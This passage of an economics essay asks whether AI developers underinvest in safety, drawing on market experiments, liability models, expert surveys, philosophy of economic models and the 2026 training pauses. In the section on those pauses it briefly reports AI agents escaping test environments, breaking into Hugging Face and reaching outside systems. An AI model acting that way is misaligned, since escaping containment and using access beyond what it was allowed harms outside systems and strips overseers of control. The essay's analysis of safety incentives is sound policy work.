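These buyers also suggest how outsiders could influence a company they have no dealings with. In Shavell's model, customers push a firm towards safety only because they fear for themselves. If they also care about other people, even a firm that seeks only profit will sell a safer product for a high enough price. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that consumers bought a larger share of responsible products when they had more income. Rich customers might therefore pay an AI company to protect outsiders, but the extra they pay would have to cover the cost of the precautions.

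### When somebody else would do it anyway

Plott's traders ignored the damage, but the Swiss buyers didn't. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), suggests that the difference depends on whether a person who refuses to trade can prevent the harm.

In their experiment, each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. They compared markets in which each person could trade only one unit with markets in which anyone could supply the whole demand. Someone who stayed out of the one-unit market could reduce the total number of trades, but in the unrestricted market somebody else could always make the trade instead.

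The one-unit market partly weakened people's restraint, even though in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment the people deciding alone repeated their decisions as often as the traders did. This is some evidence that repetition does not explain everything. In the unrestricted market, however, people traded about as much as if nobody had cared about the vaccines. About 83 per cent tried to make trades that would earn them almost nothing and do relatively large harm, compared with 16 per cent in the one-unit market.

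To test whether this happened because a few unscrupulous people made most of the trades, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people whose earlier choices were all close to average, and told them so. These groups traded just as much. In a further test, the researchers showed some participants selected results from earlier sessions, and those who came to believe that more of the others were trading traded more themselves. Yet people considered trading about as inappropriate in the unrestricted market as in the other markets, so others' trading had given them an excuse to trade without changing their minds about what was right.

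The excuse is sometimes valid, because if somebody else would make the same trade anyway, refusing saves no vaccines. A person who trades may therefore still care about the children. Plott's traders may have had the same excuse, since each could buy or sell several units, whereas the Swiss markets allowed each participant only one trade at a time.

An AI developer who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system is in a similar position. In Tan's model, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the developer's decision, and it would even if the developer cared about everyone's loss as much as their own. So developers who believe they are replaceable may behave like pure profit-seekers without being selfish. It therefore matters whether they are right, since a developer who could delay the rival or make the result safer is not fully replaceable.

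### What a partial conscience changes

These experiments count against the assumption that everyone cares only about money. But the externality argument can do without it. Suppose that the company in the example based on Shavell's model, which has assets of $800 billion, also cares somewhat about the harm it can't pay for. If it counts a share a of that harm, it minimises

x + p(x)(y + a(L − y))

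where x is care, p(x) the risk, y the company's assets and L the harm, as before. With a = 0, this is Shavell's selfish firm. With a = 1, the company chooses the best amount of care for everyone. Anywhere in between, it takes too little. The table gives its spending on care in billions of dollars and the risk that remains.

| Share of the unpaid harm it counts | Care, harm of $5 trillion | Risk | Care, harm of $50 trillion | Risk |
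|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 1 in 400 | 4.2 | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 1 in 610 | 8.1 | 1 in 2,860 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 1 in 1,450 | 11.1 | 1 in 12,700 |
| All | 7.8 | 1 in 2,500 | 12.4 | 1 in 25,000 |

The argument therefore requires only that companies count harm to others at less than its full value, which is a much weaker assumption than pure profit-seeking. The experiments support this assumption for many people. For example, anyone who took 20 francs for themselves when 60 would have gone to the leprosy patient valued a franc for the patient at less than a third of a franc for themselves.

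But the weaker premise also weakens the conclusion. A company that counts half of the harm still underinvests, though with the smaller catastrophe its risk is less than twice the best level, while the selfish company's is more than six times that level. Unlike liability for a selfish company, even a small conscience leads a company to spend more on care when the possible catastrophe is worse, provided that its concern grows with the number of victims.

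### Students, small sums and certain harm

None of these experiments tests the more specific prediction that people take less care when they are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for an accident. Plott gave every trader a payment each round so that the damage wouldn't leave anyone with a loss. His results therefore show only how people treat harm that falls on others.

The sums were also tiny. Plott's sessions without a tax or limit were meant to earn each student about $5, and the mouse experiment involved €10. An AI executive may have billions of dollars at stake, so the temptation is much greater, but so is the possible harm. Experiments in which students choose between small amounts can't show whether a person's restraint grows with both. The New England bankers had far more to lose than the students and still took bigger risks when the law protected their wives' property, which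 is some reason to doubt that larger stakes make people more conscientious.

Executives also aren't a random sample of people. Someone may start an AI company out of ambition or out of fear of what others would build, and these motives could make them more or less careful than a student. Executives share decisions with boards, investors and employees, too. Irlenbusch and Saxler suggest in *Social responsibility in market interaction* that people may feel less responsible in a market because at least two parties share responsibility for each trade. In a company with thousands of employees, each person's share could feel very small. On the other hand, executives make decisions under public scrutiny, whereas students seldom face consequences for their choices after they leave the laboratory.

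Perhaps the biggest difference is how certain the harm is. Participants who took the money knew that the mouse would die or that the donation would not be made. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model faces a small and disputed chance of a disaster that might come years later. Somebody who would refuse €50 to let a mouse die might still accept a one in a thousand chance of killing many people, especially if they could persuade themselves that the chance was zero.

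## What AI developers have done

Studying AI developers directly would avoid the question of whether their executives resemble oil drillers or students. But underinvestment is the gap between the amount a company spends on safety and the amount that would be best for everyone, and nobody has measured the second amount.

Jones's calculations of that amount range from nothing to more than 8 per cent of GDP. In the United States, where GDP is about $30 trillion, 8 per cent would be $2.4 trillion a year. So if a company announced that it spent $5 billion a year on safety, we couldn't say whether that was too little, even if we knew what share of the total it should pay.

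### Budgets and head counts

No leading developer seems to publish a figure for its safety spending, and the first *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies. Such a figure would also be hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also more useful to paying customers. Securing a model against theft protects both the public and the company's most valuable property. A company that counted all of this as safety spending could report a large safety budget without spending anything purely to benefit outsiders.

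The available figures are partial and fairly old. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about six people familiar with the team responsible, that the team never received close to that share. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

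Stephen McAleese made a broader count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed organisations that work on AI safety, including charities, and estimated each one's full-time staff, for a total of about 600 people doing technical research and 500 doing other work, such as policy. At $1 million a year each, the technical researchers would cost $600 million a year. Anthropic alone has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power over the coming years, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. But safety research uses computing power too, and outsiders don't know how much of it the researchers get.

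### Promises and competition

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The externality argument would lead us to expect a condition like this, since a pause protects everyone, but the company that pauses bears the cost alone.

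However, a company that cared about everyone might adopt the same condition if it expected a rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway. Anthropic's chief executive gives a reason of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. We therefore can't infer from the policy whether its writers were more worried about shareholders or about people outside the company.

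Mowshowitz finds a similar condition in the prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic will voluntarily let in outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The business plan centres on AI that helps build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without this. Companies write prospectuses for investors, though, so this one may make Anthropic sound more commercial than it is.

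OpenAI has also delivered less than it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

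Meanwhile, development has accelerated. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, look at its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that speed, even if the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old speed. Faster progress leaves less time to find out what a new model might do, but it doesn't prove underinvestment, because AI may speed up safety research too.

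### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also held back models or training during 2026.

| Company | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to October |
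| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, still held back in mid-November |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks from November |

Most of the pauses followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, another OpenAI agent got out of a supposedly closed environment and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of Anthropic's models entered outside computer systems during security tests.

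In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for greater caution: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's risk policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. Anthropic suspended some of its security tests and reassigned engineers to work on alignment and security.

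OpenAI resumed training its most capable models in October, after cutting off their internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI had used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents look for weaknesses in its training environments. The agents found some in almost every service that gave models limited access to the internet. This was spending on safety, although the article doesn't give the amount.

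The companies say that their caution has hurt them commercially. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow down releases. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that the September pause had really set the company back against its competitors, and asked for shared standards so that cautious developers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. On the same day Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

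Both companies also supported a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". But supporting a letter requires little sacrifice, and in models of racing firms even a selfish developer may want everyone to slow down. The pauses are better evidence because the companies gave up time.

It is hard to check how much the companies gave up by pausing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see when training starts. The post still concludes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing new products in the meantime, including two ten days before its shares began trading. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from a small French site that checks AI companies' promises, notes that OpenAI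 released a model four days after announcing its September pause. These releases don't break any promises, since a company can stop training new models while it sells finished ones. But they mean that the companies gave up part of their future lead and little of their current income.

Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay. It may also be about as long as a leading company can wait without losing its lead. Holding back Mythos for four months was probably a bigger sacrifice. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't, which would be consistent with a partial conscience.

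### Concern for outsiders or for the company

The pauses may be a sign that developers care about people who could never make them pay compensation. If so, the third premise of the externality argument, that nothing else makes up for missing incentives, is at least partly false. But the developers may instead have paused to protect themselves from lost customers, new regulations or a lower share price.

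Their own statements support both readings. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman saying that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. A day earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported him saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. OpenAI itself needs that confidence as much as anyone does.

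Anthropic's prospectus is more explicit about costs to the company, as the law requires. In it, Anthropic says it delayed training its next model to protect the model and its intellectual property from theft. Anthropic also warns that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. That gives even a selfish developer a reason to prevent incidents and to want its rivals restrained. The reason to prevent incidents is limited, though, because a developer that causes one shares the damage to the industry's reputation with its competitors.

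Safety can also attract staff. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. If he is right, reputation encourages some precautions that liability can't, because competitors become safer without anyone having to care about strangers. But reputation rewards only the precautions that job candidates can find out about. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise a practice just because they want Anthropic to hire them.

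A pause after an incident is weaker evidence than it seems, because a selfish company would also become more careful after learning that its technology was more dangerous than it had thought. The invented company from earlier has assets of $800 billion and could cause $5 trillion of harm. Suppose it learns from an incident that the risk at every level of spending is twice what it had believed, so that with no precautions the risk would be 4 per cent rather than 2. All sums are in billions of dollars.

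| | Before the incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| What the company spends on care | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| What would be best for everyone | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Shortfall | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The company's shortfall hasn't changed even though it spends a third more on safety, which journalists would probably report as a change in priorities. We can learn about underinvestment from the pauses of 2026 only if we know whether the companies responded by more than their own potential losses justified. Amodei says no particular incident prompted Anthropic's latest delay, so that case is a little more informative, although Anthropic still had its own property to protect.

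Anthropic's share price doesn't settle whether the delay was a sacrifice. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it, WPXI reports, but Tech Trenches points out that a widely followed share index was adding the company that day, which forced many funds to buy. Investors had also known since October that the company had delayed training by more than a month. They evidently weren't alarmed by the delay, but we can't tell from the rise whether they welcomed it.

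Anthropic's legal form allows it to consider outsiders' interests, but how much weight they receive depends largely on what a few people want. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors neglect this balance, but doesn't let the people affected do so. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. However, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

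### What could tell the two readings apart

Precautions that don't benefit the company would be the best evidence that it cares about outsiders. Protecting a model from theft is weak evidence, since a selfish company would do that too. A developer would provide stronger evidence by giving up a profitable product because of a danger that no customer, journalist or regulator was likely to discover. The new evaluators might be able to report such decisions, if their agreements allow it. They could also compare how a company responds to equally alarming test results when one will become public and the other won't. A company that cares about outsiders should take both equally seriously.

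Laws that apply only to larger companies offer another test. Illinois' SB 315, an AI safety measure, has a revenue threshold, and California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers just above and just below such a threshold may differ little except in their legal duties. If developers already spend what they think the safety of outsiders requires, those just above the threshold should spend about the same as those just below it. If they respond mainly to costs others impose on them, spending should jump at the threshold.

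Comparing total spending could be misleading, because companies above the law's revenue threshold have to produce reports and hire people to write them, which could raise spending without making anyone safer. A better measure would be precautions that the law encourages but doesn't specify, such as how long a company tests a model before releasing it. Some companies might also keep their revenue just below the threshold, and the most careless would have the strongest reason to do so. Researchers should therefore record what each company did before the law took effect and compare the changes, as Akey and Appel did with chemical plants.

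A jump in safety spending at the threshold would show that companies' concern for outsiders had not been enough to make them take some useful precautions. No jump would be harder to interpret, because companies below the threshold may expect to cross it soon, and those above it may doubt that anyone will enforce the law. There may also be too few developers near the threshold for a reliable comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above it, and they may not behave like a company that makes $500 million a year. The test also couldn't measure how far any company's spending is from the best amount. Companies would have to disclose their safety spending to somebody, which would be useful even if the test failed.

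### What 272 experts can add

Since we can't observe the gap, we might ask people who know the industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated 24 kinds of risk for the five years ahead, mostly keeping to subjects they knew.

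The experts saw a mismatch between those who could prevent harm and those who would suffer it. For nearly all the risks, the typical expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with them, but often as only moderately vulnerable. The public was rated more vulnerable than responsible. The experts also gave competition between developers or states a 17 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

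These answers fit the externality argument, but they don't measure whether developers spend enough on safety. For example, airlines are responsible for preventing crashes and passengers are vulnerable to them, but airlines may still spend plenty on safety.

The part of the study closest to the question compares two futures, one in which companies and governments carry on as before and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The experts thought that such efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition to 7 per cent, and of one caused by AI with dangerous capabilities from about 22 to 12 per cent. If measures that are worth their cost could reduce the danger that much and nobody is taking them, somebody is underinvesting. But the experts had to assume that the efforts were cost-effective and imagine for themselves what they might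 be. The study also combined governments with companies, so governments might be responsible for most of the underinvestment.

The experts' agreement is evidence of underinvestment only if they would have answered differently had developers been spending enough. Some probably would have, since the panel included people from industry, who may have seen a company reject a precaution because it cost too much. But an academic who has never worked at an AI company may expect underinvestment because economic theory predicts it. If 200 people have learned the same theory, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the theory.

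The survey's wording makes this problem worse. According to its definition of competitive dynamics, an AI race increases the risk that developers will release "unsafe and error-prone systems", so participants read part of the theory before rating that risk. They also saw one another's reasons between rounds, which can correct mistakes but makes their final answers less independent. When the study discusses why developers might not act on their responsibility, it cites the economics of moral hazard, in which people take less care because others bear the losses. It would be circular to use the theory to explain the experts' answers and then cite those answers as independent support for the theory.

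The sample may also lean towards pessimism. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Other respondents nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

A survey of people who work at AI companies could ask about what they have seen themselves, including which precautions they proposed, what these would have cost and why managers rejected them. An engineer who saw a company abandon a useful test because a rival was about to release a model could report this without knowing what an externality is.

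## What connects an economic model to the world

Some experts expect AI developers to underinvest in safety because economic theory predicts it, and that theory relies on proofs like Shavell's. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A roofer can use Pythagoras's theorem to calculate the length of a rafter if the corner is square, but he has to measure the corner to know that it is. Shavell proved that a hypothetical firm takes too little care if its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause and it considers only its own costs. We still need a reason to believe the same of OpenAI or Anthropic.

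Economists and philosophers have offered such reasons since the 1830s, and they don't agree. Some of their accounts imply that the externality argument doesn't compare AI companies with anything. Others imply that it rests entirely on a comparison with other companies, such as chemical companies, even if nobody mentions them.

### Premises that seem obvious

Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that economists start from premises that nobody who understands them seriously disputes. Two examples are that people can rank their preferences and that nobody knows for certain what will be scarce in future. He thought we don't need controlled experiments to establish these premises because they are "so much the stuff of our everyday experience".

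The behavioural premise of the externality argument can also look obvious. Anyone who has split a restaurant bill equally among ten friends has probably felt tempted to order the lobster, since the others pay nine tenths of the price. If that kind of experience is enough to support the premise, the argument needs no evidence from past markets and hardly any analogy, only the assumption that executives are like other people. Evidence that they aren't would weaken the argument, but finding that chemical companies had always cleaned up their pollution would hardly matter.

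The obvious premises, such as that people have consistent preferences, are too weak to imply underinvestment. Someone who would give a stranger his last £10 before buying himself lunch has consistent preferences too. We also need to know what people prefer. In the laboratory, nearly half of those deciding alone let a mouse die for €10, and the rest refused. Everyday experience supports the milder premise that most people count harm to strangers at less than its full value. But that experience is mostly of individuals, and a board of directors choosing a safety budget may not behave as an individual would.

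We could protect the premise that a company minimises its own costs from all counterexamples by stretching the meaning of "costs", but it would then give us no reason to expect underinvestment in safety. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, discuss the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. A player who wants only money should keep it all. If some players give part of it away, an economist can reply that they like fairness and are still choosing what they like best. We could likewise say that a company that spends heavily on strangers' safety is minimising "its own costs", because a disaster would make its executives miserable. The premise would then fit every company, careful or careless.

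### Tendencies and what outweighs them

John Stuart Mill, writing a century before Robbins, claimed less for economics. He described what people do insofar as they pursue wealth, and he knew they also pursue other things. His economic laws are therefore tendency claims, which state what one cause does by itself, though other causes may outweigh it in a real case. For example, gravity pulls down on a balloon even while the balloon rises.

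On this reading, the externality argument is that a company has less reason to prevent harm if nobody can charge it for that harm, whatever other reasons it has. This could be true even of a company that spends more than enough on safety because its founders are afraid of dying. The argument for this tendency doesn't depend on past markets. Mill thought that anyone could confirm that people desire wealth by looking inside themselves or at the people around them (de Marchi 1986, *Mill's Unrevised Philosophy of Economics*).

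Predicting what AI companies will actually spend requires more than knowing a tendency. Mill argues in *A System of Logic Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843) that our confidence in a science that reasons from causes to real events comes from "the accordance between its results and those of observation a posteriori", not from the reasoning itself. On this view, we should trust the deduction as far as it agrees with what we observe.

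For AI, the wait for a test could be long, or it could be short and end badly. In another passage de Marchi quotes, Mill concedes that the only case suited to testing a prediction about society may be the one it predicts, so that the test "comes too late to be of any avail for practical guidance". If the prediction is that companies will let a catastrophe happen, waiting to test it means risking the catastrophe.

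We could look at past markets in the meantime, but de Marchi and the philosopher Daniel Hausman (not Catherine Hausman, the economist who studied nuclear reactors) disagree about how Mill would have used them. In a 1981 paper, Daniel Hausman read *A System of Logic* as requiring observations to support an economic claim before we accept it as a law. On that reading, the polluters and bankers are part of the evidence for the tendency itself. De Marchi replies that in economics Mill wanted observations only to show how far a prediction is off, and therefore how much the theory leaves out. If de Marchi is right, the reactors that stayed safe under profit-seeking owners show how strong other causes were, but don't cast doubt on the tendency.

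That makes claims about tendencies suspiciously hard to refute. We could equally claim that humans have a tendency to live forever, which illness and accidents always outweigh. A tendency helps us make predictions only if we know roughly how strong it is and how it combines with other causes.

Mill thought that causes in society combine like forces in mechanics, so we can study each one separately and add up the results. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, finds Mill's argument for this inadequate. Mill pointed out that societies consist of individuals, but it doesn't follow that the causes acting on those individuals add up.

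The models of AI races contain causes whose effects don't simply add up. In Shavell's model, a company takes more care the more it would lose in a catastrophe. In Tan's model of a race, that loss cancels out of the decision, so a larger loss doesn't make the company more cautious. Measuring how potential losses affect companies without rivals, then subtracting a little for competition, would therefore give the wrong answer for companies in a race.

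### Trusting the assumptions more than the tests

Daniel Hausman defends a revised version of Mill's method, which Sugden sets out in four steps. An economist starts from credible generalisations about causes, adds simplifications, deduces a prediction and tests it. If the prediction succeeds, everything used to derive it gains support. If it fails, she compares possible explanations of the failure. She will usually change the model and keep the basic generalisations, because the evidence for them outweighs a single failed prediction.

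Hausman illustrates the idea with a sick patient. One doctor prescribes penicillin because it cured other people with the same symptoms, and another because she knows what is causing the symptoms and how penicillin works. Both rely on observation, but only the second could treat a patient whose symptoms were completely new.

AI might be such a patient. On Hausman's account, the externality argument applies to OpenAI the general claim that, other things being equal, firms take less care over harm they can't be made to pay for. It doesn't infer anything from OpenAI's resemblance to a Texas oil driller. The drillers, the New England bankers and the students who traded in Plott's laboratory are all evidence for the general claim, much as the patients in an old trial are evidence about penicillin. Evidence from past markets is useful, but other kinds of evidence could replace it.

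"Other things being equal" can excuse any failure, so Hausman sets conditions for using the phrase. According to de Marchi, his 1981 paper had three:

- The claim must be the kind of statement that could be a law.
- Within some natural class of cases, it must usually hold even without the excuse.
- Economists must know some of the causes that interfere with it.

The externality argument's general claim fits the evidence fairly well. Field studies of liability mostly find effects in the direction it predicts, and where firms were careful even without full liability, economists can often explain why. The nuclear reactors, for instance, probably stayed safe because shutdowns cost their owners money.

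Hausman now also requires such an excuse to have consequences that we can test separately, and the one about the reactors does. If that excuse is right, profit-seeking owners should be more eager to repair faults that interrupt production than to strengthen a containment building. If they were equally eager to do both, we would need a different excuse. A few more such failures, in several industries, would be a good reason to doubt the general claim, and with it the argument about AI.

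Sugden objects that Hausman's method doesn't describe how economists use their best models. Many of their assumptions are neither credible generalisations nor merely ways to exclude interference. In the version of Shavell's model used here, the firm makes decisions as if it were one person, faces only one kind of accident, is exactly risk-neutral and knows how much each dollar of care lowers the risk. No company is like that, and nobody includes those details when they claim that AI developers underinvest.

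But a deduction can't establish more than its premises contain. Let v stand for everything about the firm apart from its assets y and the harm L, and v* for the particular features that the model gives it. The proof shows that

if v = v*, a firm with y < L takes too little care

whereas the argument about AI needs something like

for any realistic v, a firm with y < L takes too little care.

The first statement keeps all the conditions, so it would be true even if every AI company were very cautious. The second drops them and claims more than the proof shows. It isn't strictly true either, since Beard found that a firm which pays for care out of the assets at stake can take too much care. That exception hardly matters for catastrophes, as we saw earlier, but it took another model to find it.

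### An invented firm

Sugden thinks we draw conclusions about the world from a model by induction, reasoning from particular cases to a general claim. He sees a model as an invented world rather than the real world with the complications removed, and thinks we can learn about the real world from it if the two are similar enough.

One of Sugden's examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars, in which sellers know how good each car is and buyers don't. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of £2,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If owners' values are spread evenly upwards from zero, the average car on sale is worth £1,000 to its owner and £1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay £2,000. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer. No real market has collapsed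 in quite this way, and Sugden notes that Akerlof offered almost no evidence about the used car trade. Economists still think they learned something about real markets from Akerlof's model.

Sugden explains how with an example about cities. Someone who has seen racial segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland too, because the housing markets of large industrial cities probably work in similar ways. Thomas Schelling studied segregation with coins on a checkerboard. In one version, a coin moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board usually ends up sharply divided, even though a coin can stay put when most of its neighbours are of the other kind. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's. Perhaps we can learn about a real city from an imaginary one like the checkerboard,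 just as we can from another real city.

On this account, the externality argument is an analogy. It doesn't need a past industry, because we can reason from Shavell's imaginary firm to AI companies as we would from Baltimore to Cleveland. But AI companies have to resemble that firm. Anyone who dismisses oil drillers as too unlike OpenAI, and then relies on Shavell's proof, should explain why OpenAI resembles his imaginary firm more than it resembles an oil driller.

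Sugden has more confidence in a result if it survives changes to the model. In Shavell's model, the firm still takes too little care over a huge, unlikely disaster if it pays for care out of its own assets, or if it gives some weight to the harm it does to others. The ranking of negligence and strict liability is less robust, because small changes to the model can alter it. But these checks only compare one model with another, and Sugden accepts that they can't be enough to connect a model to the world.

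He also asks whether the invented world is credible, as a realistic novel is. Readers accept a character who never existed as long as he acts in character. A model's assumptions should likewise fit together and fit what we know about real causes, but a detail such as exact risk-neutrality is as harmless as a character's invented age.

The model's assumptions about what people know matter more. For AI, the argument requires a developer who understands the risk of catastrophe well enough to decide exactly how much safety is worth buying, and a public that can't judge the risk or can't do anything about it. This is somewhat plausible, since developers test their systems and the public doesn't. But developers may know little more than anyone else about the chance of extinction, which makes a model that gives them exact odds less believable.

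A difference between AI companies and past polluters weakens the argument only if it also separates AI companies from the firm in the model. Past markets still help us judge which invented firms are credible.

Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, denies that the step from model to world is induction. We can generalise from some members of a natural kind to others, but model cities and real cities don't form a natural kind. At best, he argues, the model represents the causes at work in a real city. The model can then suggest an explanation. Cleveland is segregated and checkerboard cities become segregated, so perhaps the same mechanism is at work in both. But another mechanism might produce the same pattern, so this is only a potential explanation until we have excluded the alternatives.

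The externality argument would explain Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause, but so would a sincere worry about rivals or ignorance of the danger. Two tests that don't involve past markets could help separate these explanations. We would need the company's private estimates of the risk to rule out ignorance. To rule out the worry about rivals, we could look for precautions that wouldn't have delayed the company at all and see whether it took them.

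His criticism affects the externality argument less when people use it to predict, because then they aren't explaining an observation. They reason that a cause produces underinvestment in the model, that the cause is present at AI companies, and that we should therefore expect those companies to underinvest. Sugden describes this form of reasoning too, but anyone who uses it must similarly show that nothing else at those companies prevents the effect.

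### A model as one more case

*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) goes further than Sugden. It suggests that economists often treat a model as one more case that someone can compare with a real problem, as they might an experiment or a historical episode. On this view, neither the model nor the experiment has special authority.

Their example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the first should offer as little as possible and the second should accept. An experiment that turns out differently refutes the theory if the theory is meant as a general rule. If the theory is meant as a case, both can stand, and a person preparing for a real negotiation has to decide whether it is more like the theory or the experiment.

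An economist who thinks this way doesn't have to say where a model applies. Gilboa and colleagues report that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman once said that psychologists define the limits of their models carefully, while economists find theirs useful in all sorts of examples. Shavell wrote about the owners of power stations, but we can still compare the firm in his model with an AI company if the two seem similar enough.

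Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether AI developers will neglect safety. The adviser collects some cases, decides how similar each one is to AI, and gives it a weight.

| Case | Suggests neglect? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shavell's imaginary firm | Yes | 4 |
| Texas oil drillers | Yes | 2 |
| New England bankers | Yes | 1 |
| Nuclear reactors with new owners | No | 2 |
| Fudenberg and Koh's imaginary firms, at a high risk | No | 1 |

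The cases that suggest neglect outweigh the others by seven to three. A colleague thinks AI companies have as much to lose from an accident as reactor owners do, so he raises the weight of the reactors from two to six, which makes the two sides equal. Neither person has made a logical error, and no proof could settle their disagreement.

Here the argument rests entirely on analogy. It does not need past markets, but there is no reason to leave them out, since they have the same standing as the models. Any case that resembles AI but suggests that firms do not underinvest in safety weakens the argument.

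This account fits how people argue about AI policy quite well, but it is odd to treat models and observations alike. An economist can build another model in an afternoon, and we may learn no more about real firms from twenty models in which firms neglect strangers than from one, whereas we would learn much more from twenty industries than from one. The adviser could give the extra models very little weight, but the account doesn't require her to. Gilboa and colleagues say that they are describing how economists work and don't claim that it is the best way. So they may have explained why economists find Shavell's model instructive without showing that it should persuade anyone else.

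### Theory as criticism

In their 2018 article, Gilboa and colleagues describe a more modest use of theory, which is to find flaws in reasoning. Suppose people buy 10 million bottles of wine a year, and a government expects a new tax of £1 a bottle to raise £10 million. An economist points out that people may buy less wine once it costs more. She may not know how much less, so she can't say what the tax will raise, but she has shown that the government overlooked a possible fall in sales.

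They distinguish prediction from criticism by how many of the reasonable ways to model a situation lead to the same conclusion. A theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows in all of them. It can criticise an argument by showing that the argument's conclusion follows in only some of them, or in none.

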